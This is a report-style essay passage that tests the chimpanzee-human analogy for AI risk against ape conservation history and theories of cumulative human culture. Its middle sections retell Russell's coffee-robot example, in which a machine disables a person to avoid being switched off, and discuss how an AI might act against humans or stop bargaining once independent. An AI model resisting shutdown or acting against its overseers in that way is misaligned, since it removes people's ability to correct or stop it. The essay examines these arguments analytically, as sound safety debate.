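Wessling and colleagues list the main threats to chimpanzees as disease, the pet trade, poaching and habitat loss, which plantations, farms, mines and roads make worse. Logging, fires and oil-palm plantations have destroyed much of the Bornean orangutan's forest. In the Tapanuli orangutan's range, small-scale farming and logging cause around 70 percent of the direct forest loss, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026), and a hydropower plant and a gold mine also contribute. Landslides after a cyclone in November 2025 killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, about 7 percent of the species. TerraDaily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* reports that the scientists behind that estimate connect the landslides to climate change. If they are right, people burning fuel in distant countries unknowingly contributed to the deaths.

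State of the Apes' *Status of Apes* explains how industry does much of its damage. When a mining company clears forest for its site, the direct loss is fairly easy to predict, but the indirect effects are usually larger. Hunters use the company's new road, people looking for work settle nearby and need land and firewood, and closer contact with people exposes apes to human diseases. Managers typically try to leave these effects to regional governments. The company wants ore and the settlers want an income, and neither gains from there being fewer chimpanzees. In line with this account, the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance* reports that roads, human population density and GDP predict the number of apes across Africa better than forest cover does.

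Even well-intentioned projects can threaten apes. Governments trying to replace fossil fuels build dams that permanently flood forest, and wind turbines require nickel, some of which lies under ape habitat.

Hunting, a major cause of the decline, fits this pattern less neatly because hunters mean to kill the animal. When the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main list of threatened species, moved the eastern gorilla to "critically endangered" in 2016, Time reported that great apes had declined largely because of hunting. But hunters usually want meat or money, and traders who kill a mother orangutan want to sell her infant. Disease is harder to blame on people. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Great Apes* estimates that one Ebola outbreak in the Republic of the Congo in 2005 killed 5,000 great apes, and the virus also killed most of the people it infected.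 "Side effect" therefore does not describe the whole decline. In the parts people caused, they were pursuing ordinary aims, and apes were either in the way or useful to them dead or captive.

An argument that people could lose control of AI therefore requires a machine that is powerful, has its own goals and gives human welfare little weight, but not one that hates people. The comparison with gorillas may understate the danger in one respect. Gorillas could never seriously obstruct a mining company, so no company had a reason to disable them first. People could switch an AI off or build a rival, which would give an AI with conflicting goals a reason to act against them deliberately.

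### The mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in Bwindi in southwestern Uganda. Uganda began protecting the forest at Bwindi in 1991 and sharply limited logging and hunting. According to Scientific American, researchers counted 300 gorillas there in 1997 and 340 in 2006. The most recent published census found 459 in Bwindi and a small adjoining reserve. With 604 in the Virungas, the total reached 1,063. In 2018, the IUCN moved the subspecies from "critically endangered" to "endangered". A Ugandan wildlife official said in September 2026 that preliminary data from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

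Senckenberg credits decades of work by park staff, vets, governments and local communities. Tourism also helped, because nearby villages get a share of the revenue from visitors who pay to see the gorillas. People who might have seen the animals as a threat now have a reason to want them alive. Around Bwindi, residents plant trees outside the park so that they have less need to cut those inside it. A resident who runs one of these projects says in ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) that the gorillas are increasing but their forest is not.

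The mountain gorilla's recovery is the best evidence in the ape record that a dominant species can choose to protect a weaker one and succeed, though the success is modest. The mountain gorilla's IUCN recovery score, which measures how close a population is to full recovery across its historical range, is 25 percent. The assessors warn that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Protection began only after most of the damage was done, and human diseases and armed conflict still threaten the animals. Human decisions caused both this recovery and the decline of other gorillas, so the recovery confirms the dependence on humans that Russell describes, but it also shows that this dependence need not end in extinction.

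### Whether a better brain protects a species

Even the second most intelligent species on Earth may not cope better than the rest. In 2016 a team including Manuela Gonzalez Suarez and Alejandro Gonzalez Voyer compared brain size relative to body size with the IUCN's ratings of extinction risk for 474 mammal species, from the house mouse to the African elephant. They expected species with relatively large brains to be doing well, but found that these species tended to be at greater risk, according to Inside Science's *Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals* (2016).

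The researchers attribute the result to slow breeding. A large brain takes a lot of energy, and mammals that have one tend to produce fewer young, carry them longer and wean them later. Their populations therefore recover slowly when people hunt them or clear their habitat. Orangutans, for example, give birth only once every seven to nine years. Earlier work found no such increase in risk among birds, whose young develop in eggs.

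The study measured brain size rather than intelligence, and the harm from larger brains comes through slower breeding. It does not suggest that clever animals provoke more human aggression. Whatever advantage a larger brain gives seems not to have made up for the slower breeding now that people are changing the environment so fast. Susanne Shultz, a biologist who did not take part, commented that "no amount of clever thinking" can save small, hunted and scattered populations. Larger brains probably helped mammals survive in new conditions before humans spread, so the arrival of a much more powerful species seems to have changed which traits keep an animal alive.

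### The drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject an earlier step in the comparison, the assumption that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that people confuse the two because they went together in human evolution. Primates that lived in groups competed for rank, and intelligence helped them win. The wish to dominate is a separate trait, they said, and an AI will not have it unless somebody builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly accuses those who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

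Among apes, aggression towards rivals does not simply rise with intelligence, which gives some support for treating the two as separate traits. According to State of the Apes, chimpanzees and gibbons, the smaller apes of Asia, defend territories, but gorillas, bonobos and orangutans do not. Orangutans mostly live as mothers with their young, so they have no large group to dominate.

Russell replies that it doesn't matter whether anybody builds such a drive in. A machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources as subgoals of almost any objective, because it cannot achieve the objective if someone has switched it off. In an online debate with LeCun and Zador in 2019, he gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way with probability *p*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it can first press a button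 that disables the person, it succeeds every time. Its best plan is therefore to press the button, however small *p* is, even if it has no ambition or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. A safeguard would work in the coffee example. If the coffee is worth 1 and the designer sets a penalty of *c* for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. But the designer can set this penalty only if they know about the button. Russell's central claim is that people cannot specify an objective completely, so a highly capable machine will find harmful actions that nobody thought to penalize.

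The history of the apes supports Russell on one point. People cleared the orangutans' forests because they wanted palm oil, so the harm required no wish to dominate orangutans, though LeCun, Zador and Pinker may be right about where such a wish comes from. The same history bears on an objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. People can understand a harm without caring about it. Governments and companies have known for decades that roads and plantations kill apes, and they have gone on building them.

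That does not prove that every AI would behave this way. People's wants are open-ended, and more land and money nearly always help satisfy them. A machine with a limited task, a short deadline and a strong penalty for side effects would gain much less from taking control, so the strength of Russell's reply depends on the objectives developers give their machines.

### Designers and objectives

Carlsmith's main doubt about the comparison is that people design AI, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Pinker makes the objection more sharply, finding it absurd that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

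Russell accepts that people have this choice, and his research depends on it. He thinks the danger comes from AI researchers' usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimize. According to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), he warned in his Reith Lectures that year that giving a superintelligent machine the wrong objective would start a fight that people could not win. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

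A machine that is uncertain whether its plan is good has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance of doing harm worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets the owner cancel the plan whenever it would do harm, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A machine designed to pursue what its owner wants will therefore leave the off switch alone. The benefit disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often misjudges which plans are harmful.

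Learning preferences is also difficult. In an example from Russell's book that Slate Star Codex retells, a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine that doesn't allow for preferences that vary by day will miss this, while one that allows for every conceivable pattern will learn only what the person wanted at one particular moment. Russell acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had a working machine that could solve this kind of problem.

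Carlsmith sees the way developers train modern AI as another reason for caution. They adjust a system until it behaves well on the training examples, without writing its goals into it directly. Evolution also selected for results, yet humans ended up with other aims, such as enjoying sex while using contraception. People have far more control over training than gorillas had over human evolution, but less than an engineer has over the design of a bridge.

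The value of that control depends partly on whether people can undo mistakes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI could do at the time, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and fix problems as they appear, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second attempt. The fate of the gorillas cannot settle this disagreement, because gorillas never had a chance to control how humans developed.

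### Care and bargaining

The analogy also leaves open whether the stronger party would care about the weaker. Humans have cared about apes unevenly and often late, and mostly where somebody had the money and authority to act. An AI might care much more about humans, if its developers succeed in making it do so, or it might not care at all. Russell asks whether humans can keep their autonomy as well as their lives, and even a caring AI might protect only their lives, as a well-run park protects mountain gorillas from most hunters without giving them any say over its boundaries.

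Gorillas also cannot bargain. Mountain gorillas earn Uganda a lot of money, yet they cannot ask for more forest in return or refuse to appear for tourists. Humans could bargain with an AI by making it an offer, holding it to an agreement and withholding things it needs. While an AI depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips, it would have a reason to trade with them. That reason would weaken once it could do the work itself or easily take what it needed. Human laws and tools might keep it dependent for longer, but we cannot judge how much longer from the apes, which have neither.

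## The case that accumulated culture, not the individual brain, brought human power

Each human generation inherits laws and tools from the one before. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson think this inheritance, more than the power of any single brain, made humans so successful. Humans are unusually good at *cultural learning*, which means acquiring skills and knowledge from others by imitation, teaching or language. This produces *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and technique that improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

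In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich contrast their view with one held by Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. On the rival view, other animals have narrow mental abilities suited to particular problems, while humans can reason about cause and effect and so improvise tools, traps and poisons wherever they live. Learning from others then spreads the best ideas with little effort. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, and their view does not imply that a chimpanzee with an Inuit teacher would do well in the Arctic. But they deny that greater individual intelligence is enough to explain human success.

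### Explorers who starved

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region wore caribou-skin parkas whose bell shape trapped heat. They stitched waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. With no trees to burn, they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole, covered most of it with snow, laid a bit of down over the remaining gap and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Driftwood, horn and antler are weak when stretched, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew along the side of the bow that stretches. A newcomer would need most of this knowledge, and much more, before the end of the first winter.

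Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships and three years' food, and became trapped in the ice at King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd's *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation. Inuit have lived in the region for at least 700 years, and the local name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik, the local Inuit, how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived to complete the passage. Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, but in two years they did not work out how to survive there.

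Franklin's expedition shows that intelligence was not enough to survive in the Arctic, but it doesn't compare people who had culture with people who had none. The men had inherited a sophisticated culture of their own, suited to ships and tinned food. Lead from the tins may have weakened them, and they had to feed 129 people in a region where the Inuit lived in small groups. A list of famous disasters also leaves out any explorers who survived without local help.

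The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because the same community lost its tools and later got them back. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older members who knew how to make them, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found people who had no kayaks, no bows and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without these tools, they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the char in their streams. They were intelligent, remembered the tools and badly needed them, but in about 40 years they failed to work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their later kayaks had the broad Baffin Island shape instead of the sleek West Greenland one. Their population, which had been shrinking,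 began to grow.

### Why imitation alone is not enough

Copying other people usually takes less effort than finding things out, but Boyd and colleagues explain why that alone doesn't make a species better off. Suppose that the best local technique brings a hunter a benefit of 10, and that working it out takes effort equivalent to 2, which leaves 8. The first imitators get the full 10 without that effort, so imitation spreads. But the environment changes, and as imitators increasingly copy other imitators, more of what they learn is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when its average benefit also falls to 8, so the whole population averages 8, just as it did before anyone imitated.

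Culture therefore helps a population only if it also improves the information that people can copy. People can improve it by trusting their own observations when the evidence is clear and copying others when it is not. They can also start from an existing design. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, whereas someone who starts from nothing will probably never make a good one. People can also copy whoever is most successful, and combine one person's bow with another's way of attaching the sinew, without knowing which feature caused the success.

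Greenland hunters developed the modern kayak keel without anyone setting out to design it. Once they had guns, they found that a kayak veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, embarrassed, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where the plates turned out to steady the kayak enough for shooting. Small improvements over the next 50 years led to the modern keel.

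Sometimes a person's own reasoning makes things worse. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) retells Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who sensibly stopped halfway through the work because the food already tasted fine would slowly poison the family. Copying every step is safer, and children tend to do so even when a step looks pointless.

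### The arithmetic of copying fidelity

*Copying fidelity* is the chance that a learner acquires a skill correctly. Suppose that one master teaches one pupil, who later teaches another, and that each lesson succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that the skill survives *n* lessons is *pⁿ*. Adding up 1 + *p* + *p*² + … gives the average number of lessons up to and including the first failure:

average life of a skill = 1/(1 − *p*)

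| Copying fidelity | Average life in lessons | Chance of surviving 20 lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | about one in a million |
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% |

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the example of an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 in the chance of passing on a skill. This doubles the skill's average life because it halves the rate of failure. A poor copier gains much less from the same five points, since going from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the average life only from 2 lessons to 2.2.

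If accumulated culture brought human power, a small cognitive gain can still have a large effect, as the chimpanzee-human argument requires. But the gain is in learning from others, and it helps an animal little if its companions know nothing useful.

In real communities, more than one person learns each skill. If three people learn it, and any one of them can teach the next three, the skill disappears only when all three fail in the same generation. If their failures are independent, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − *p*)³ generations, which is 1,000 at a fidelity of 0.90 and 8,000 at 0.95. Raising fidelity from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore makes the skill last eight times as long, compared with twice as long when there is only one pupil. The failures are not independent if an epidemic kills all the teachers together, as it did among the Polar Inuit.

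*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) describes a simulation in which brains and social learning evolve together. When social learning was already widespread at the start, cumulative culture evolved under many conditions once the fidelity of copying passed about 0.85. When most individuals began by learning alone, a more plausible starting point according to the paper, it required a fidelity of nearly 1. The modellers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the results suggest why so few species have cumulative culture. Copying accurately brings an animal little benefit until others have useful knowledge to copy, and little of that knowledge accumulates without accurate copying.

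### Tasmania and the size of a population

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) used related reasoning to explain why Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tool than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, and fewer than their own ancestors. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, people 7,000 years ago left one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared.

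In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Let α be how far a typical learner falls short, β how much learners vary, and *N* the number of people who learn from one another. The average change in skill per generation is then

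Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the bell-like curve Henrich uses for imperfect imitation. A larger group is more likely to contain a pupil who surpasses the master. Suppose that α is seven times β for a difficult skill and four times β for an easy one. The group needs about 616 learners to maintain the difficult skill but only about 31 for the easy one. If rising seas reduced a network of 1,000 learners to 200, people would keep the easy skill and gradually lose the difficult one, though nobody had become less intelligent.

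Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They point out that people in small societies learn much of what they know from their parents, and that if everyone copied only a parent, population size would have no effect. People could also respond to a loss of skill by practising more. A group that now caught 90 fish a day instead of 100 with its nets might keep using them, since it had fewer people to feed.

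Their evidence from Tasmania is more damaging to Henrich's model, which predicts that a shrinking population will lose its most difficult skills first. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make.

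Fishing is an even worse example of a lost skill. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, but Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. European visitors also reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. People who had only forgotten how to catch fish would presumably have eaten fish that others had caught, just as the Polar Inuit took up leisters as soon as they saw them again. A change in taste or a taboo seems more likely than a lost skill.

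Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, use Henrich's original mathematics to answer the objection about parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction *q* of the time and otherwise copy a parent, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *q*. Skills then improve or decline more slowly, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same unless *q* is exactly zero. The reply also cites Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. The calculation answers the mathematical objection, but Henrich and colleagues postpone their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and say that "little hinges" on it.

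The two sides also disagree about the wider evidence. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compare population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity. Two, including one of ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six did not, and four of them linked complexity only to environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure because complexity depends on how many people share information, and neighbouring groups may share a great deal. This objection is reasonable, but it also weakens any result in their favour that relies on census figures.

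Laboratory results are mixed too. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews experiments in which larger or partly connected groups were more likely to accumulate improvements. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), paper planes improved over the generations when people could see one predecessor's planes, but not when they could see those of two or four. Comparing more planes may have overloaded their memory.

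Population size is therefore the weakest part of the cultural account. The claim that people rely on knowledge they could not reinvent does not depend on population size, and the Polar Inuit case supports that claim even without the Tasmanian evidence.

### Improvement without understanding

People might inherit techniques but improve them mainly by understanding how they work. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with students in Lille, France. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel rolls faster if its weights are close to the axle, and gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the front.

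The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to 145.7 at the end of the fifth's, closing almost three-quarters of the gap to the maximum of about 154. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5. Guessing would give about 3.3.

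In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of the wheel. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle understood that principle better, but they understood the role of the centre of mass less well.

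The students' understanding did not need to grow for the wheel to improve, but it may still have helped. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin praises the experiment but points out that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, and did not tinker at random. They avoided many bad wheels from the start. The experiment had no group of weaker reasoners, so it can't show how much slower progress would have been without that partial understanding.

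*Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (2022) cites another study with a similar set-up, in which understanding did speed up improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) objects that students who use a computer and learned basic physics at school are poor stand-ins for early humans making a bow and poisoned arrows. The Lille experiment still refutes the strong claim that a technology can improve only as fast as its users' understanding of it.

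### Technical reasoning

The psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, think researchers have focused too much on social learning. They give the main role to *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another from their physical properties, such as whether a stone is hard enough to cut a branch. They regard this as a non-social ability that each person brings to a problem.

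Their view is consistent with a limit of the fidelity calculation, which is that perfect copying preserves a skill forever but never improves it. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* (2025) identifies two drivers of cumulative culture, high-fidelity transmission and innovation, and notes that transmission has received most of the attention. The paper's brain scans suggest that the two are hard to separate, because people who watched others make tools used the brain network that supports technical reasoning. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), Zwirner and Thornton had people make baskets and found that teaching helped but was not essential. They suggest that a person who finds a discarded tool beside the remains of a meal may be able to infer how it was made, at least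 if the tool is simple.

More than 20 commentaries accompanied Osiurak and Reynaud's article. Whiten (2020), in *Refining our understanding of the "elephant in the room"*, agrees that researchers had "truly neglected" non-social thinking, but finds some details of the account problematic and recommends newer comparisons of chimpanzees and humans. Moll, Nichols and Pueschel (2020), in *Shared intentionality shapes humans' technical know-how*, reject the separation of social and non-social thinking. They argue that human technical thinking makes no sense apart from shared intentionality, the capacity to form goals with others and know that those goals are shared. Other critics doubt that cumulative technology always requires technical reasoning, or that such reasoning is unique to humans, since wild chimpanzees use tools for many purposes.

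Understanding matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) borrows Plato's example of a traveller who knows which road leads to Larissa but not why. If the road floods, a traveller who also knows why has a better chance of finding another. Likewise, people who know why a bow works can adapt it when the usual wood runs out.

Individual ability may also determine whether there is anything to copy. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) presents a model in which poorly informed populations could not support reliable social learning, because individuals' behaviour gave others too little information. Very well-informed individuals had little need to learn from others. If so, better brains and better copying each made the other more useful, and human success cannot be divided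 neatly between them. Premise 3 of the chimpanzee-human argument, that cognition explains the difference in power, still holds in a modified form. Cognition was necessary, but much of its value came from knowledge that others had already accumulated.

### What came first

Human children are far better than young chimpanzees at absorbing culture, but this ability may have developed after the human and chimpanzee lines split, in which case it did not cause the split. Similarly, chihuahuas are much smaller than wolves, but small size did not cause dogs to diverge from wolves. People have lived with culture for thousands of generations, and natural selection has favoured those who could learn from it, so their skill at learning could be partly a result of culture.

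*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists the cultural account alongside hypotheses that give the main role to the spread of grassland, long-distance running, better food that could sustain a larger brain, or the need to outwit and form alliances with others. Fire could also have come first, since cooking reduces the energy needed for digestion. Several of these explanations may be true of different periods.

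In Henrich's view, accumulated know-how and larger brains drove each other, with no single first cause. Know-how favoured larger brains that could learn it, and larger brains added to the know-how. Yudkowsky took the growth of the brain as a sign that further thinking kept bringing benefits. On Henrich's account it did, but partly because there was more and more to learn. The same extra brain tissue might have been much less useful to an ape that had to discover everything for itself.

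### What follows for AI

Some writers on AI use the cultural account against the chimpanzee-human argument. If people owe their power to an enormous store of inherited knowledge, the gap between the species is weak evidence that a better mind would become powerful by itself. These writers also expect steadier progress in AI. Chimpanzees had almost no accumulated knowledge to learn from, so natural selection did little to make them good at learning it, and without good learners knowledge did not accumulate. Language models have had access to most of the written record from the start, and their developers have always trained them to use it.

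AI systems already learn from the human record, so they may start with many of the benefits that humans took thousands of generations to accumulate. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet, an AI can also copy knowledge directly and almost perfectly. The cultural account is therefore a good objection to the idea that a lone machine could become powerful by pure thought, but a much weaker objection to the idea that many AI systems could become powerful by learning from people and from one another.

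*Continuing the takeoffs debate* weighs three explanations for why chimpanzees never developed advanced cultural skills, each with different implications for AI, and assigns them probabilities it calls very rough. It gives a 40 percent chance that the main reason is that such skills are not very useful to animals with weaker general and social abilities. Culture would then become useful quite suddenly once a species copied accurately enough, and AI might improve suddenly for a similar reason. The post gives 45 percent to the possibility that evolution did not select for these skills directly, partly because a speaker gains little by informing a listener who may never return the favour. This explanation best fits Christiano's forecast of smoother progress. The post gives the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that the skills were too complex for animals with those weaker abilities to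 acquire.

The written record of human knowledge is also incomplete. Arctic hunters judge from the colour and texture of sea ice whether it will bear their weight, and much of this kind of knowledge has never been written down. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was for but could not build one. An AI system with the entire written record would know far more than they did about the design, but it might still need practice, or help from experienced builders, to make a working kayak.

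Perfect copying would also stop skill from improving, according to Henrich's equation. Learners who copy without error never fall short, so α is zero, but they never differ either, so β is zero and the average skill stays the same however large *N* becomes. A million identical AI systems that all tried the same thing would discover no more than one of them would. To accumulate knowledge faster than people do, they would have to try different things, find out which ones worked and share the results.

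## The case that the human step can happen only once

Learning to accumulate knowledge is the leading candidate for a threshold that a species can cross only once. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) describes two changes of this kind, which he calls "zero-to-one" differences. One is symbolic language, which lets any educated person learn things no chimpanzee can, such as the history of life or the limits on space travel. The other is cumulative technology, since only humans improve on their ancestors' inventions.

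Vinding argues that people can extend these gains but not repeat them. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists discovered natural selection once, and he expects later refinements to matter less. He also argues that both leaps came late, since early humans presumably had much the same potential as people today and most of the gap opened over the following millennia, as knowledge and tools improved each other. He concludes that a better "brain" in one machine would not by itself achieve what took a whole civilization to achieve, and that a sudden takeoff by a single AI is unlikely. He does not consider this a reason for complacency about AI.

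The planets are a favourable example for this case, because predictions of their motion are already close to perfect. Nobody can predict nearly as well which drug will cure a disease or what a rival government will do, and a mind that could would gain a great deal. Vinding's example of energy is weaker still, because it leaves out the food that both species digest. Excluding food, chimpanzees harvest no energy, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. But eight billion human bodies running at about 100 watts each use some 25 quintillion joules a year, so the world's fuel and power stations add perhaps ten to thirty times that amount. When food is counted for both species, the human gain is a multiple instead of a leap from zero, and an increase of that kind can happen again.

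### Understanding a more capable mind

Part of Vinding's case concerns whether humans could understand a superintelligence. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) disputed the common claim that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to ants or goldfish. He argued that the sciences of mind already have concepts for describing animals, people and computers, and that people can use these to picture a "zoo of possible minds" and work out when somebody would want to build each kind. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson adds that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, a limitation humans do not share.

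Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a computer built around a star. Physics limits how much such a machine could compute, and the speed of light would delay any message it sent to another star. Game theory suggests that programs inside it would compete for its finite resources. Chimpanzees cannot reason about human politics in anything like the way humans can reason about this machine.

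Hal Finney (1998) replied in a mailing-list discussion that ants can also predict some aspects of human behaviour. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a few correct predictions as proof of understanding, but Hanson and Naam claim to grasp general principles, which ants do not. The more serious problem is that such principles may help little in a contest. A chess beginner knows the rules Stockfish follows and its goal, but still loses every game against it.

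### Yudkowsky's chain of replies

Yudkowsky considered the one-time argument seven years before Vinding's essay. Section 3.2 of his 2013 paper contains an exchange between a sceptic and a defender of the chimpanzee-human argument.

The sceptic argues that individual brains may explain less of the Moon landing than they seem to, because humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Yudkowsky compares this to a portfolio of shares and bonds that returned 20 percent overall, where a higher return on the shares implies a lower return on the bonds. Similarly, the more of human success one credits to population or writing, the less one can credit to better brains.

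The defender answers that these causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees wired together to transfer skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. The sceptic grants this but points out that no single brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries. Unless another invention of that kind is still to come, most of the gain was a one-time event.

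The defender then suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and transfer complete skills. The sceptic finally replies that the first 1 percent might be worth far more than the other 99.

### A model of pooled thought

A simple model, devised for this report and not taken from Yudkowsky, shows how that could be true. Suppose that *N* equally able minds each think for themselves, and that each can also use a fraction *c* of the thinking that every other mind does. The thinking available to any one of them is then

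effective total = 1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

| Pooling efficiency (*c*) | Effective total for 100 million minds | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | about 10,000 times |
| 1% | about 1 million | about 100 times |
| 100% | 100 million | about 100 times |

Going from no pooling to 1 percent multiplies the total by about a million, while going from 1 percent to 100 percent multiplies it by only about a hundred. The model also reproduces two comparisons in Yudkowsky's paper. A thousand minds that pool 1 percent of their thinking have a total of 11, compared with 1 for 100 million isolated minds. But a thousand minds that pool perfectly reach only 1,000, far less than the million that 100 million minds reach at 1 percent.

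The first step is huge only if a population starts at exactly zero. A population that already pools 0.01 percent of its thinking gains a hundredfold by reaching 1 percent, the same as it would gain by going from 1 percent to 100 percent. Wild chimpanzees learn some tool use from one another, so zero is not quite the right starting point for them. A little sharing also brings great returns only in a large network. In a group of 50, pooling 1 percent of everyone's thinking raises the total only from 1 to about 1.5.

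The model also holds the number of minds and their speed constant, but AI could change both. Suppose AI systems pool knowledge perfectly, think a hundred times faster than people and are a hundred times as numerous. Each of the three changes multiplies the total by about a hundred, so together they multiply it by about a million, as much as the first step did. Even if Vinding is right that nobody can cross the human threshold again, AI could gain as much by extending what humans already do. Real gains would be smaller if the machines duplicated one another's work or had to wait for experiments.

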